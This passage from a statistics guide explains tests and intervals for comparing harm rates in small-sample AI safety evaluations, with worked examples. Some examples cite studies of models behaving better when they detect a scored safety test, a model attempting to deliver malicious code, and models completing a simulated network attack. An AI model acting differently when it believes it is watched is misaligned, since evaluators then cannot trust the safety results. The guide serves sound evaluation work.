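Boschloo's test works the same way but uses Fisher's p-value to decide which tables are at least as uneven as the observed one. For 0 harmful runs against 4, it gives a p-value of 0.061. Its p-value is never larger than Fisher's and is often much smaller. For 1 against 6, for instance, Fisher's test gives 0.091 and Boschloo's gives 0.046.

The mid-p value is a simpler adjustment to Fisher's test. It counts only half the probability of splits as uneven as the observed one, which lowers the p-value from 0.106 to 0.053. Some software halves only the probability of the observed split and counts the equally uneven split in the opposite direction in full, which gives 0.080. The mid-p value's false positive rate can exceed the threshold, but in practice it rarely does so by much.

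| Test | p-value, 0 of 20 against 4 of 20 |
|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.035 |
| Pearson, N − 1 version | 0.037 |
| Barnard | 0.039 |
| Fisher, mid-p | 0.053 |
| Boschloo | 0.061 |
| Fisher | 0.106 |
| Pearson with Yates's correction | 0.114 |

### Should the test fix the total?

Statisticians have argued since the 1940s about whether a test should treat both the row totals and the column totals of a table as fixed. Both were fixed in Fisher's best-known example. Muriel Bristol claimed she could taste whether the milk had gone into the cup before the tea, and Fisher proposed giving her eight cups, four of each kind. She would know there were four of each, so she would also sort them four and four. A safety evaluator, by contrast, fixes only the number of runs. *Alternative Tests for Contingency Tables* applies several tests to a tea-tasting result in which Bristol places three cups of each kind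 correctly.

Defenders of Fisher's test reply that this doesn't matter, because the total number of harmful runs carries almost no information about which configuration is worse. They therefore see no reason to average over totals that didn't occur. Fixing the total also removes the unknown true rate from the calculation. Defenders can point out that Pearson's test wrongly rejects independence 10.6% of the time among experiments that produce exactly four harmful runs. Its overall false rejection rate looks acceptable partly because many other experiments produce three harmful runs or fewer, where it can't reject at all. An evaluator who has seen four harmful runs knows that her experiment wasn't one of those. George Barnard gave up his own test after Fisher criticised it.

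Critics of Fisher's exact test hold that a threshold of 0.05 should limit how often a procedure wrongly finds a difference over repeated experiments, and that the total number of times the behaviour occurs, which the test treats as fixed, would vary between those experiments. Fisher's test stays within the limit, but its false positive rate is so far below 5% that it misses real differences. Its defenders respond that researchers should report the p-value and not treat 0.05 as a boundary.

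Most recent advice favours giving up the fixed total or reducing its effect. Ian Campbell recommended in 2007 using the N − 1 version of Pearson's test when every expected count is at least 1, and an exact test otherwise. His rule would give p = 0.037 here. Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake (2009), in *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables*, favour tests such as Barnard's and Boschloo's, which keep the false positive rate within the chosen threshold and generally have more power than Fisher's. They consider the old objection that these tests need too much computation to be moot. In one of their examples, with 1 success among 34 patients in one group and 7 among 34 in the other, Pearson's test gives p = 0.024 and Fisher's gives 0.054.

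The extra power can reduce the number of runs needed. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 3% from one of 20%, an evaluator needs 60 runs per configuration with Fisher's test and 52 with Boschloo's or the mid-p version. But practice has been slow to change. *Chi Square versus Fisher's Exact* (2009), a CTSpedia help page for clinical researchers, includes an answer which reports that Lydersen and colleagues advise never using Fisher's test without the mid-p correction. The next answer recommends Fisher's test whenever an expected count is below 5.

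Boschloo's test is probably the best default for most safety evaluations because it keeps the false positive rate within the chosen threshold under the design that evaluators actually use. Whichever test the evaluator picks, the evidence is still four harmful runs, and relabelling one of them would raise all seven p-values above 0.05.

### More than two configurations

Fisher's test extends to tables of any size. With all the totals fixed, the probability of a table is the product of the factorials of its row and column totals, divided by the factorial of N and by the factorials of all its cells. The p-value is the sum of the probabilities of all tables no more probable than the observed one.

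If the evaluator adds a third configuration, also with 20 runs and no harm, all four harmful runs are still under one configuration. Random dealing would put them together under any one of the three only 3.0% of the time, so the p-value falls from 0.106 to 0.030. (The chi-squared approximation gives 1.4%, which is too low.) The p-value falls because the 20 extra clean runs are further evidence that harm is normally rare, but it would be misleading to add clean configurations after seeing the result.

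Large tables can have too many possible arrangements to list, so a Monte Carlo permutation test randomly shuffles the outcomes across configurations many times. If b of m shuffled tables are at least as uneven as the observed one, the usual estimate of the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). Adding 1 to both numbers counts the observed table as one of the arrangements and keeps the estimate above zero.

The chi-squared curve can give a badly wrong p-value when a table has very small expected counts, as an example from *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) shows. Annotators rated 1,250 responses from two OpenAI models on four levels of harm severity and three levels of relevance to the prompt. Neither rating is a model configuration, but the test works the same way. Only 7 responses had the highest severity and only 29 had the lowest relevance, so the expected count for responses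 with both is 0.16. The table's X² is 50.17 with 6 degrees of freedom, for which the chi-squared curve would give a p-value of about 4 in a billion. The paper used 50,000 random shuffles instead, which gave a p-value of 3 in 10,000.

The tiny expected count explains most of that gap. If three of the seven most severe responses were among the 29 least relevant, that cell alone would add almost 50 to X². This occurs in about 4 of every 10,000 shuffles, which is far more often than 4 in a billion. The permutation p-value is also uncertain because it is based on about 15 shuffles out of 50,000. It could easily be off by half, but an error of that size doesn't matter when the threshold is 0.05.

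The association that Hu and colleagues found came from the medium-severity responses. Only 64% of these 39 responses were fully relevant, compared with 91% of all the others. Fisher's test on this contrast gives p = 0.0000057, much smaller than the p-value for the whole table, because the contrast leaves out the noisy cells. If the researchers chose medium severity after seeing the table, this p-value is too small, but multiplying it by 4 for the four severity levels still gives only about 0.00002.

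### When the count is zero

Even if none of 100 runs is harmful, the true rate may be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. The bound is about 3% for 100 clean runs and about 14% for 20, slightly below the 15% that the approximation gives. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 clean runs. The rule assumes independent runs, so 100 clean runs on 20 scenarios could justify a bound anywhere from about 3% to 14%, depending on how strongly repeats of the same scenario agree.

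The simplest confidence interval for a rate, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), fails completely at zero. It estimates the noise from the observed rate p̂, so an observed rate of zero implies no noise, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the noise from each candidate rate. It keeps every rate p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. With z = 1.96, that gives

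( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

For zero harmful runs, the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²).

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes a rate if, at that rate, either the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one or the probability of a count at least as low is below 2.5%. Its coverage, the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true rate, is therefore never below 95%. However, the interval is usually wider than necessary.

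| Harmful runs | Simple interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 16.1% | 0 to 16.8% |
| 4 of 20 | 2.5 to 37.5% | 8.1 to 41.6% | 5.7 to 43.7% |
| 0 of 100 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 3.7% | 0 to 3.6% |
| 1 of 300 | −0.3 to 1.0% | 0.06 to 1.9% | 0.01 to 1.8% |

The upper limits for 0 of 100 exceed the 3% given by the rule of three because a two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% error on each side. The last row shows Mythos 5.1's single attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. The model's true rate on such scenarios could plausibly be several times the reported 0.3%.

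The simple interval for a difference has the same problem. For 4 of 20 against 0 of 20, it runs from 2.5 to 37.5 percentage points because it treats the zero rate as known exactly. Newcombe's method builds the interval from the two Wilson intervals. Its lower limit is the observed difference minus √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²), where l₁ is the lower Wilson limit for the higher rate and u₂ is the upper Wilson limit for the lower one. The resulting interval runs from almost exactly 0 to 41.6 points, which fairly reflects a borderline case. Lydersen (2018), in *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables*, complains that researchers commonly use the simple interval where it performs poorly, although better ones exist.

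Odds ratios need a different repair, because a zero makes the ratio zero or infinite. The usual one is to add one half to every cell. For the table here, this gives (4.5/16.5)/(0.5/20.5) ≈ 11, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 223. The 11 is largely a product of the chosen constant, since adding a tenth to every cell would give 51. The width of the interval is the more honest part of the result. (Penalised logistic regression is a more principled version of the same idea.)

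### Comparing two configurations with Bayesian methods

A decision-maker would probably want to know how likely it is that the second configuration is more harmful. A Bayesian analysis gives this probability, which a p-value does not, but it requires a prior, a distribution describing which rates are plausible before any runs. The convenient choice is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters. Under Beta(1, 1), all rates from 0 to 100% are equally plausible. After the runs, the evaluator adds the number of harmful runs to the first parameter and the number of harmless ones to the second to get the posterior, the updated distribution.

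With a Beta(1, 1) prior for each configuration, 0 of 20 gives a Beta(1, 21) posterior and 4 of 20 gives Beta(5, 17). The probability that a draw from the second posterior exceeds a draw from the first is 97.6%. A computer usually estimates this probability from a few thousand random draws, but this case has an exact formula.

The gap between that result and Fisher's less decisive 0.106 is smaller than it looks. Half of 0.106 is 0.053, the one-sided p-value, which is also the posterior probability that the first configuration is worse under a Beta(1, 0) prior for the first and a Beta(0, 1) prior for the second. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, credit this correspondence to Patricia Altham, who proved it in 1969. Fisher's test is cautious in the sense that it matches a Bayesian analysis whose priors favour the opposite of the observed result as strongly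 as possible, with the first configuration almost always harmful and the second almost never.

The uniform prior also suits most safety evaluations poorly, because few evaluators think a 90% harm rate is as likely as a 1% rate. Priors concentrated on low rates change the result unevenly.

| Prior for each configuration | Average rate under the prior | Probability that the second is worse | Average difference under the posterior |
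|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 97.6% | 18 points |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 97.4% | 13 points |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 97.0% | 3 points |

The choice of prior hardly affects the direction of the estimated difference but greatly affects its size, so an evaluator who reports the size should show it under more than one prior.

All three priors also treat the two configurations' rates as independent. If the configurations differ by a single sentence in the system prompt, their rates are probably similar, and a prior that links them would give a probability below 97%.

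### How well the intervals perform in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data, where the true rate is known. In each experiment they drew 100 true rates. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100), or 80,000 datasets in all, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. They repeated the experiments with five random seeds. The simple interval relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in their title), by which averages of many independent values are approximately normal.

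For a single rate, the simple 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 runs, and did worse with fewer. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, also fell short of 95%. If all 20 observed runs are harmless, every resample is harmless too, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, as the simple interval does. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals from a uniform prior both came close to 95% at every sample size, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

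In small samples, the simple interval for the difference between two configurations again contained the true value too rarely. For odds ratios, the interval that corresponds to Fisher's test contained the true value more often than its nominal rate implies, as expected from a conservative test. It was infinitely wide in 43.5% of datasets with 3 runs per configuration, 17% with 10, 6.5% with 30 and 1.9% with 100. The interval becomes infinite when certain cells of the two-by-two table are zero, so these percentages would be much higher for rare harms. With a true rate of 1%, for example, 100 runs produce no harm 37% of the time. The Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage for both measures.

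Bayesian intervals with uniform priors performed well partly because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from a uniform distribution. A Bayesian interval has the right average coverage by construction when the true rates come from its own prior. They therefore repeated the simulations with other distributions of true rates. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, but still generally covered the true rate at least as well as the simple interval.

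None of those extra simulations concentrated on very rare outcomes. The lowest distribution of rates averaged 17%, and the most extreme fixed rate for a single configuration was 95%, which is equivalent to 5% with the labels swapped. At rates closer to zero, an interval based on the uniform prior can miss the true rate every time. After no harmful runs out of 100, the usual 95% Bayesian interval, which cuts 2.5% from each end of the posterior, runs from 0.025% to 3.6%. A true rate of 1 in 10,000 lies below that interval, and any harmful runs would only move the interval further up, so coverage at that rate is zero. Averaging coverage over uniformly drawn rates hides this almost completely. When the count is zero, the evaluator should instead cut the whole 5% from the top of the posterior and report only an upper limit, which here is 2.9%, close to the 3% given by the rule of three.

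### Two versions of one model on a cyber range

Expensive evaluations produce small samples even when the outcome isn't rare. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed it in 6 of 10.

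The two sets of attempts are comparable only if they followed the same protocol. Each set had ten attempts at the same 32-step range, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The budget matters because AISI found that performance was still improving when the model reached the limit. AISI does not state whether the prompts and scaffold also stayed the same, so a change in either could account for some of the difference.

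Even if the protocols matched, the completion counts are weak evidence of improvement. Fisher's test gives p = 0.37, and Pearson's, the most lenient test here, gives 0.18. Newcombe's interval for the change in the completion rate runs from −12 to +60 percentage points. With uniform priors, the probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher true rate is 90%, which is a reasonable summary of the evidence from ten attempts each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier checkpoint, but their true rates could still differ greatly in either direction.

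AISI concluded that later versions of one model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier AI can do, based partly on results from a second range, "Cooling Tower". The newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never did. AISI doesn't say how many attempts the earlier checkpoint made. If it made ten, an exact test that combines the two ranges gives p = 0.07, which is much stronger evidence than either range provides alone.

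Counting only completed attacks also ignores most of the information about each attempt. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones", and a rank test on the number of steps reached in each attempt could detect an improvement that completion counts miss. But the test would have to treat each attempt, rather than each step, as one observation, because a model that gets stuck at step 10 never reaches the next 22.

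## Tests when every configuration faces the same scenarios

The tests so far assume that runs under one configuration are independent of runs under another. A matched design violates this assumption because every configuration gets the same scenarios. These tests then tend to miss real differences, as may have happened in Wang and colleagues' gender comparison.

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 scenarios once under configuration A and once under configuration B.

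| | Harmful under B | Not harmful under B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful under A | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not harmful under A | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| All | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The ordinary chi-squared test compares 10 harmful runs out of 100 with 18 out of 100 and gives X² = 2.66, p = 0.10. It assumes that each configuration had its own random draw of 100 scenarios, so the variation it allows for includes the chance that one draw was more provocative than the other. That can't happen here, because A and B faced the same scenarios. If A and B had equal true rates of harmful runs, and their outcomes agreed as often as they do in this table, the test would reject independence at the 0.05 threshold only about 0.4% of the time.

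Applying the chi-squared test directly to the four inner cells of the table above is also a mistake. It gives X² = 28.9 and a tiny p-value, but it tests whether scenarios that provoke harm under A also tend to provoke it under B, which is nearly always true even when A and B have the same harm rate.

### McNemar's test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the standard test for such data in 1947. A's rate is (8 + 2)/100 and B's is (8 + 10)/100. The 8 scenarios that are harmful under both cancel out of the difference, so only the 2 and the 10 matter. These 12 scenarios are the discordant pairs. If the two configurations have the same true rate, a discordant scenario is equally likely to fall on either side, like a fair coin. The exact p-value is therefore the chance that 12 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 10 to 2:

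2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² = 158/4,096 = 0.039

With b scenarios harmful only under B and c only under A, the number of heads in b + c tosses has mean (b + c)/2 and variance (b + c)/4. Squaring the gap between b and its mean, and dividing by the variance, gives the large-sample version of the test:

X² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here the statistic is 64/12 = 5.33, which with 1 degree of freedom gives p = 0.021, about half the exact value. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), a study of whether aligning a model against one bias worsens others, uses the exact version when there are fewer than 10 discordant pairs. As with Fisher's test, there is little reason to switch to the approximation for slightly larger counts. The exact test can't reach 0.05 with fewer than six discordant pairs, because even five that all go the same way give p = 0.0625.

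The scenarios on which A and B agree have no effect on the p-value. If neither configuration had caused harm in 9,980 scenarios instead of 80, p would still be 0.039, but the risk difference would be 0.08 percentage points instead of 8. An evaluator should therefore report the risk difference as well. Some studies, such as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) on coding prompts, report the matched odds ratio, b/c. Here it is 5, with an exact 95% interval from 1.07 to 47, while the ordinary odds ratio from the two rates is 2.0. The matched ratio estimates how much B multiplies the odds of harm within a given scenario, while the ordinary ratio compares the odds across the whole set.

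A paired test can use a scenario only if it has a valid label under both configurations, so missing runs can change which scenarios the test covers. *Scam2Prompt* (2025), an audit of models for malicious web addresses in their output, compares seven models with McNemar's test, once including the effect of the models' content filters and once using only the 637 of 1,377 prompts that every model completed. Filters probably block the more suspicious prompts, so a ranking on those 637 may not hold for the full set.

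### The paired standard error

For a confidence interval, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference between the two scores on each scenario. If dᵢ is the difference on scenario i and d̄ is the average over n scenarios, the standard error of d̄ is

√( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

In the example, d is 1 in ten scenarios, −1 in two and 0 in the rest. The standard error is 3.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval for B's excess harm runs from 1.4 to 14.6 points. The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 4.9 points and an interval from −1.6 to 17.6.

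Pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where x_A and x_B are a scenario's true probabilities of harm under A and B. The reduction is therefore large when the same scenarios tend to be dangerous under both configurations. If the scores have equal variance under both, pairing reduces the variance by a fraction equal to their correlation. Miller gives an example with a correlation of 0.5 and says the variance falls by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. This looks like an arithmetical slip, because the covariance of 1/24 in his example would halve the variance, from 1/6 to 1/12. He then uses 1/9 to calculate a sample size of 969 questions, when about 730 would be enough.

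The correlation in the A and B example is 0.54, and pairing cuts the variance by 52%. The evaluator would have had to double the number of scenarios to get the same precision from separate sets. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models, and he asks developers to publish them. A reader who has the correlation r and the two separate standard errors can then calculate the paired one:

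SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B

The method also works for graded scores, such as the harm scores of Machado and colleagues. But it relies on a normal approximation and fails in the same way as the simple interval for a single rate, with a standard error of zero when there are no discordant pairs.

A confidence interval and a test can also disagree near the significance threshold. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) resampled whole prompt pairs to get its intervals. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the interval for the paired difference lay just above zero, while the exact McNemar test gave p = 0.0535. The paper reports both results, which is better than reporting only the one that looks stronger.

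### Changing one word in a request

*Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (Misra, Okite and Mihalcea, 2026) illustrates the value of matching scenarios. The researchers told six models that the user was a teenager and had a judge model decide whether each response was suitable. Qwen3.5-27B gave unsuitable answers to 80% of 75 ordinary requests for films and series, and to none of 43 requests about drugs, alcohol or sex. The difference is highly significant by Fisher's test, but the two sets contain different requests, so the test can't show whether the model was reacting to alarming words or to something else.

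They therefore took the 75 media requests and replaced one adjective in each with "explicit", "naughty" or "vulgar". This produced 18 comparisons, each with 75 matched pairs and its own two-sided exact McNemar test. The table shows five of these comparisons.

| Model and new word | Unsuitable before | Unsuitable after | Became unsuitable | Became suitable | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, naughty | 80.0% | 22.7% | 3 | 46 | < 0.001 |
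| Gemini 3 Flash, explicit | 33.3% | 90.7% | 44 | 1 | < 0.001 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, vulgar | 58.7% | 48.0% | 15 | 23 | 0.256 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, explicit | 60.0% | 45.3% | 12 | 23 | 0.090 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, vulgar | 60.0% | 62.7% | 18 | 16 | 0.864 |

Fourteen of the 18 p-values are below 0.001, and three of those are for Gemini 3 Flash, which got much worse. Misra and colleagues count Claude Haiku 4.5 among the five models that the words "explicit" and "naughty" made safer, but its p-values for them are 0.090 and 0.065. The evidence of improvement is strong for the other four.

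Matching made little difference to the Claude Haiku comparisons. The correlation between Claude Haiku's labels before and after adding "explicit" was only 0.09, so McNemar's statistic without the exact correction (3.46) is barely larger than the ordinary chi-squared statistic (3.24).

The design shows that the substitution caused the large changes, but not why. Asking for an explicit film is different from asking for a good film, and a model that refuses the first request may be responding sensibly to its meaning. Misra and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

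### Three or more configurations

Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to any number of configurations. Suppose the evaluator also runs the 100 scenarios under configuration C, which causes harm in 14 of them.

| Harmful under | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 6 |
| C only | 2 |
| A and B | 1 |
| A and C | 1 |
| B and C | 4 |
| All three | 7 |
| None | 78 |

If the configurations don't differ, the harmful labels within a scenario are equally likely to fall under any of them. A scenario that is harmful under all three, or under none, again provides no information. With k configurations, let G be the number of harmful runs under each configuration, L the number for each scenario, and T the overall total. The statistic is

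Q = (k − 1) × (k ΣG² − T²) / (kT − ΣL²)

The three configurations have harmful counts of 10, 18 and 14, so ΣG² = 620 and T = 42. Seven scenarios have three harmful runs, six have two and nine have one, so ΣL² = 96. This gives Q = 2 × (1,860 − 1,764)/(126 − 96) = 6.4. With k − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom, p = 0.041. The ordinary chi-squared test on the same three counts gives p = 0.26. With two configurations, Q reduces to McNemar's statistic, (b − c)²/(b + c).

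Like Pearson's test, Q doesn't identify which configurations differ. Exact McNemar tests on the pairs give 0.039 for A and B, 0.29 for A and C, and 0.34 for B and C, so the result comes mainly from A and B. (These p-values still need an adjustment for making three comparisons.)

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, studied whether models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. They put each of five notes before each of 199 harmful requests, translated the requests into five Indian languages, and gave every version, including the English ones, to four models. Within each of the 24 combinations of model and language, they used Cochran's Q to compare all five notes and McNemar's test to compare pairs of them.

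Telling the model that the conversation was a scored safety evaluation raised refusals by 13.8 percentage points on average. The increase appeared in all 24 combinations and was significant in 23. The same 199 requests appear in each combination, so the 24 results are not independent.

Comparing just two of the notes is probably more informative. Both told the model that its responses were being logged, but only one added that an AI safety team would review them. That addition raised refusals by 4.6 points (95% interval 3.6 to 5.7). Logging alone can't explain the increase, because both notes mentioned it.

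### Decisions that change with the random seed

In the "vulgar" comparison for Claude Haiku, 34 of 75 requests changed label although the overall rate barely moved. Some labels would probably change even if the requests stayed the same. Larsen (2025) measured this in *The Instability of Safety* by giving 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 sampling settings (four temperatures with five random seeds each). A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label across the 20 settings.

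The three-way labels account for part of this. In one analysis, 24.9% of prompts changed label, but only 17.8% did when partial compliance counted as compliance, and 11.4% when it counted as refusal. The judge also added some noise, giving inconsistent labels to identical responses for 9 of the 154 prompts on which Qwen 2.5 gave the same response five times.

A prompt has many chances to change label over 20 settings, so two runs disagree less often than these figures suggest. At a temperature of 1.0, a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of its five seeds 90.3% of the time, which implies that two runs would disagree on roughly 13% to 19% of prompts. Chance alone could therefore produce the 12 discordant pairs in the A and B example, even between two runs of one configuration. The evidence for a difference is that those pairs split 10 to 2. McNemar's test allows for random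 changes of label because, under the null hypothesis, they are equally likely in both directions.

Larsen also reports a chi-squared of 396.81 from a Friedman test, which ranks the configurations within each prompt and checks whether their average ranks differ. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is equivalent to Cochran's Q. Larsen ranked the four temperatures by how consistent each prompt's labels were across seeds. The result is evidence that higher temperatures make decisions less stable, but it isn't a test of whether they make models comply more often.

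The effect is also small. Kendall's W, which is the statistic divided by its largest possible value, is 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. That value implies that the test used 3,504 cases (876 prompts times four models). The four cases for each prompt are probably related, but the statistic would be highly significant even if it were a quarter as large.

### When the mix of scenarios differs

Sometimes the configurations face the same kinds of scenario in different proportions. Suppose A and B both cause harm in 30% of risky scenarios and 5% of mild ones, but A gets 80 risky runs and 20 mild ones, and B gets the reverse.

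| Scenarios | Harmful under A | Harmful under B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Mild | 1 of 20 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| All | 25 of 100 (25%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

The ordinary chi-squared test on the bottom row gives X² = 7.79 and p = 0.005, and the odds ratio is 3. Yet the two configurations behave identically in every kind of scenario. The result is due to confounding, because the riskiness of the scenarios affects the outcome and differs between the configurations. This could happen if the evaluator tested A mostly on an old set of hard cases, or if B's runs tended to crash on the risky scenarios and drop out. Collecting more data in the same proportions would make the misleading p-value even smaller.

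The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test compares the configurations within each group of similar scenarios, called a stratum, and then combines the results. In each stratum, let a be the number of harmful runs under A. If A and B don't differ, the expected value of a is the number of A's runs times the stratum's overall rate of harm. Its variance v is the hypergeometric variance that also underlies Fisher's exact test. The statistic is

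( Σ(a − expected a) )² / Σv

and has 1 degree of freedom. In the risky stratum, 30 of 100 runs are harmful, so A's expected count is 80 × 0.3 = 24. In the mild stratum it is 20 × 0.05 = 1. Both match the observed counts exactly, so the statistic is zero and p = 1.

McNemar's test is a special case of the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test in which each scenario is its own stratum with two runs. A discordant pair has an expected count of ½ and a variance of ¼, and the formula becomes (b − c)²/(b + c). The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test can handle such small strata because its approximation depends on the total across strata. The usual check on the approximation, which *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) calls the Mantel-Fleiss criterion, requires the total expected count to be at least 5 away from both the smallest and the largest possible totals.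 For matched pairs, that means at least 10 discordant pairs.

The test only removes confounding by the variables that define the strata. The configuration also shouldn't be able to affect those variables. For example, comparing Astra with Sol only within runs where the output states that the tool results were fabricated could hide a real effect of the model, because the tendency to produce that statement is part of how the two differ.

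### Effects that go in opposite directions

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test adds up the gaps between observed and expected counts across strata before squaring the total, so a positive gap in one stratum can cancel a negative gap in another. In the GPT-4 trials by Charles and colleagues, for example, the literary disguise produced more harm than the child disguise on high-risk prompts (22 of 35 trials against 15 of 43) but less on medium-risk ones (2 of 34 against 6 of 34). The literary disguise had 5.4 more harmful trials than expected in the high-risk stratum and 2 fewer in the medium-risk one. The combined test gives p = 0.19, although the high-risk stratum alone gives p = 0.014.

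Simulations in *The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test as a test of the average treatment effect* (2026) show the same weakness. One setting had four strata, groups of equal size, and a nominal one-sided false positive rate of 2.5%. When the strata had effects that averaged out to zero, the test rejected 2.46% of the time, about as often as when no stratum had an effect. When the average effect was not zero, variation between strata lowered the detection rate only slightly, from 46.5% with a uniform effect to 45.8%.

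The Breslow-Day test checks whether the odds ratio is the same in every stratum. It starts from the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, a combined estimate that is 1.64 for the two disguises. For each stratum, it finds the count that would produce this odds ratio with the observed row and column totals. The literary disguise would have about 19.0 harmful high-risk trials and 4.9 harmful medium-risk trials, compared with the observed 22 and 2. The test statistic is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the variance of the count. It has one fewer degree of freedom than the number of strata. Here the statistic is 6.8 with 1 degree of freedom, so p = 0.009.

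That p-value somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because this pair of configurations was picked for its reversal. Unlike the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, the Breslow-Day test also needs a reasonable number of runs in every stratum, so it is useless when each stratum is a single matched pair. An interaction term in a regression model tests for the same kind of difference. If the odds ratios do differ, the evaluator should report each stratum separately, especially when the direction changes.

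When there are few strata or few harmful runs, the Breslow-Day test often misses real differences between the strata's odds ratios, so a large p-value is weak evidence that the effect is equally large in every stratum. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test to compare models fine-tuned on different data. The 95% interval for the common odds ratio was 1.53 to 3.51, and Tarone's version of the Breslow-Day test gave p = 0.77, which doesn't establish that the effect was the same size in every stratum. But the separate odds ratios were all above 1, ranging from 1.71 to 2.82, so there is no sign that the combined estimate hides an effect in the opposite direction.

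## Repeated runs and related prompts

In the running example, the chi-squared test treated all 300 runs as independent and gave p = 0.045, but those runs cover only 60 scenarios. A scenario that elicits unsafe behavior once will probably do so again, so rerunning it provides less evidence than running a new one. If all five runs of each scenario had the same outcome, the last four would add nothing, and the evaluator would effectively have 20 observations per configuration instead of 100.

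Suppose the harmful runs were spread over the scenarios like this:

| Configuration | No harmful runs | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Harmful runs in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 scenarios | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 14 scenarios | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| C | 13 scenarios | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 14 |

Of the 60 scenarios, 44 have no harmful runs, compared with about 36 if the runs were unrelated. Four scenarios account for 14 of the 30 harmful runs.

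### Intra-cluster correlation and the design effect

A cluster is a group of runs whose outcomes tend to agree, such as the five repeats of one scenario. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same cluster. If scenario i has a true rate of harm pᵢ, and these rates average p, then

ρ = Var(pᵢ) / ( p(1 − p) )

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios. It is 0 if all scenarios have the same rate of harm, and 1 if each scenario either always or never produces harm. If the average rate is 10% and the correlation is 0.3, a scenario that produced harm on one run has a 37% chance of producing it on the next. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the intraclass correlation to measure how consistently an agent performs when it repeats a task.

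The effect on the variance follows from adding up runs. If one run has variance v, the total for m runs of a scenario has variance mv from the runs themselves, plus ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. That makes mv(1 + (m − 1)ρ), compared with mv for independent runs. The ratio of the two is the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 100 runs under each prompt carry about as much information as 45 independent runs. The chi-squared statistic divides squared gaps by a variance that is too small by a factor of 2.2. The corrected statistic is 6.22/2.2 = 2.83, which raises the p-value from 0.045 to 0.24.

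The evaluator can estimate the correlation from her own repeats, using a method that Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply to coding tests in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* For each scenario with observed rate p̂, she calculates p̂(1 − p̂) × m/(m − 1). The average over the 60 scenarios, 0.063, is her estimate of the variance within scenarios. The observed rates of scenarios under the same prompt have a variance of 0.039, part of which is noise from having only five runs per scenario. Subtracting 0.063/5 leaves 0.027 for real differences between scenarios, so ρ is 0.027/(0.027 + 0.063), or 0.30.

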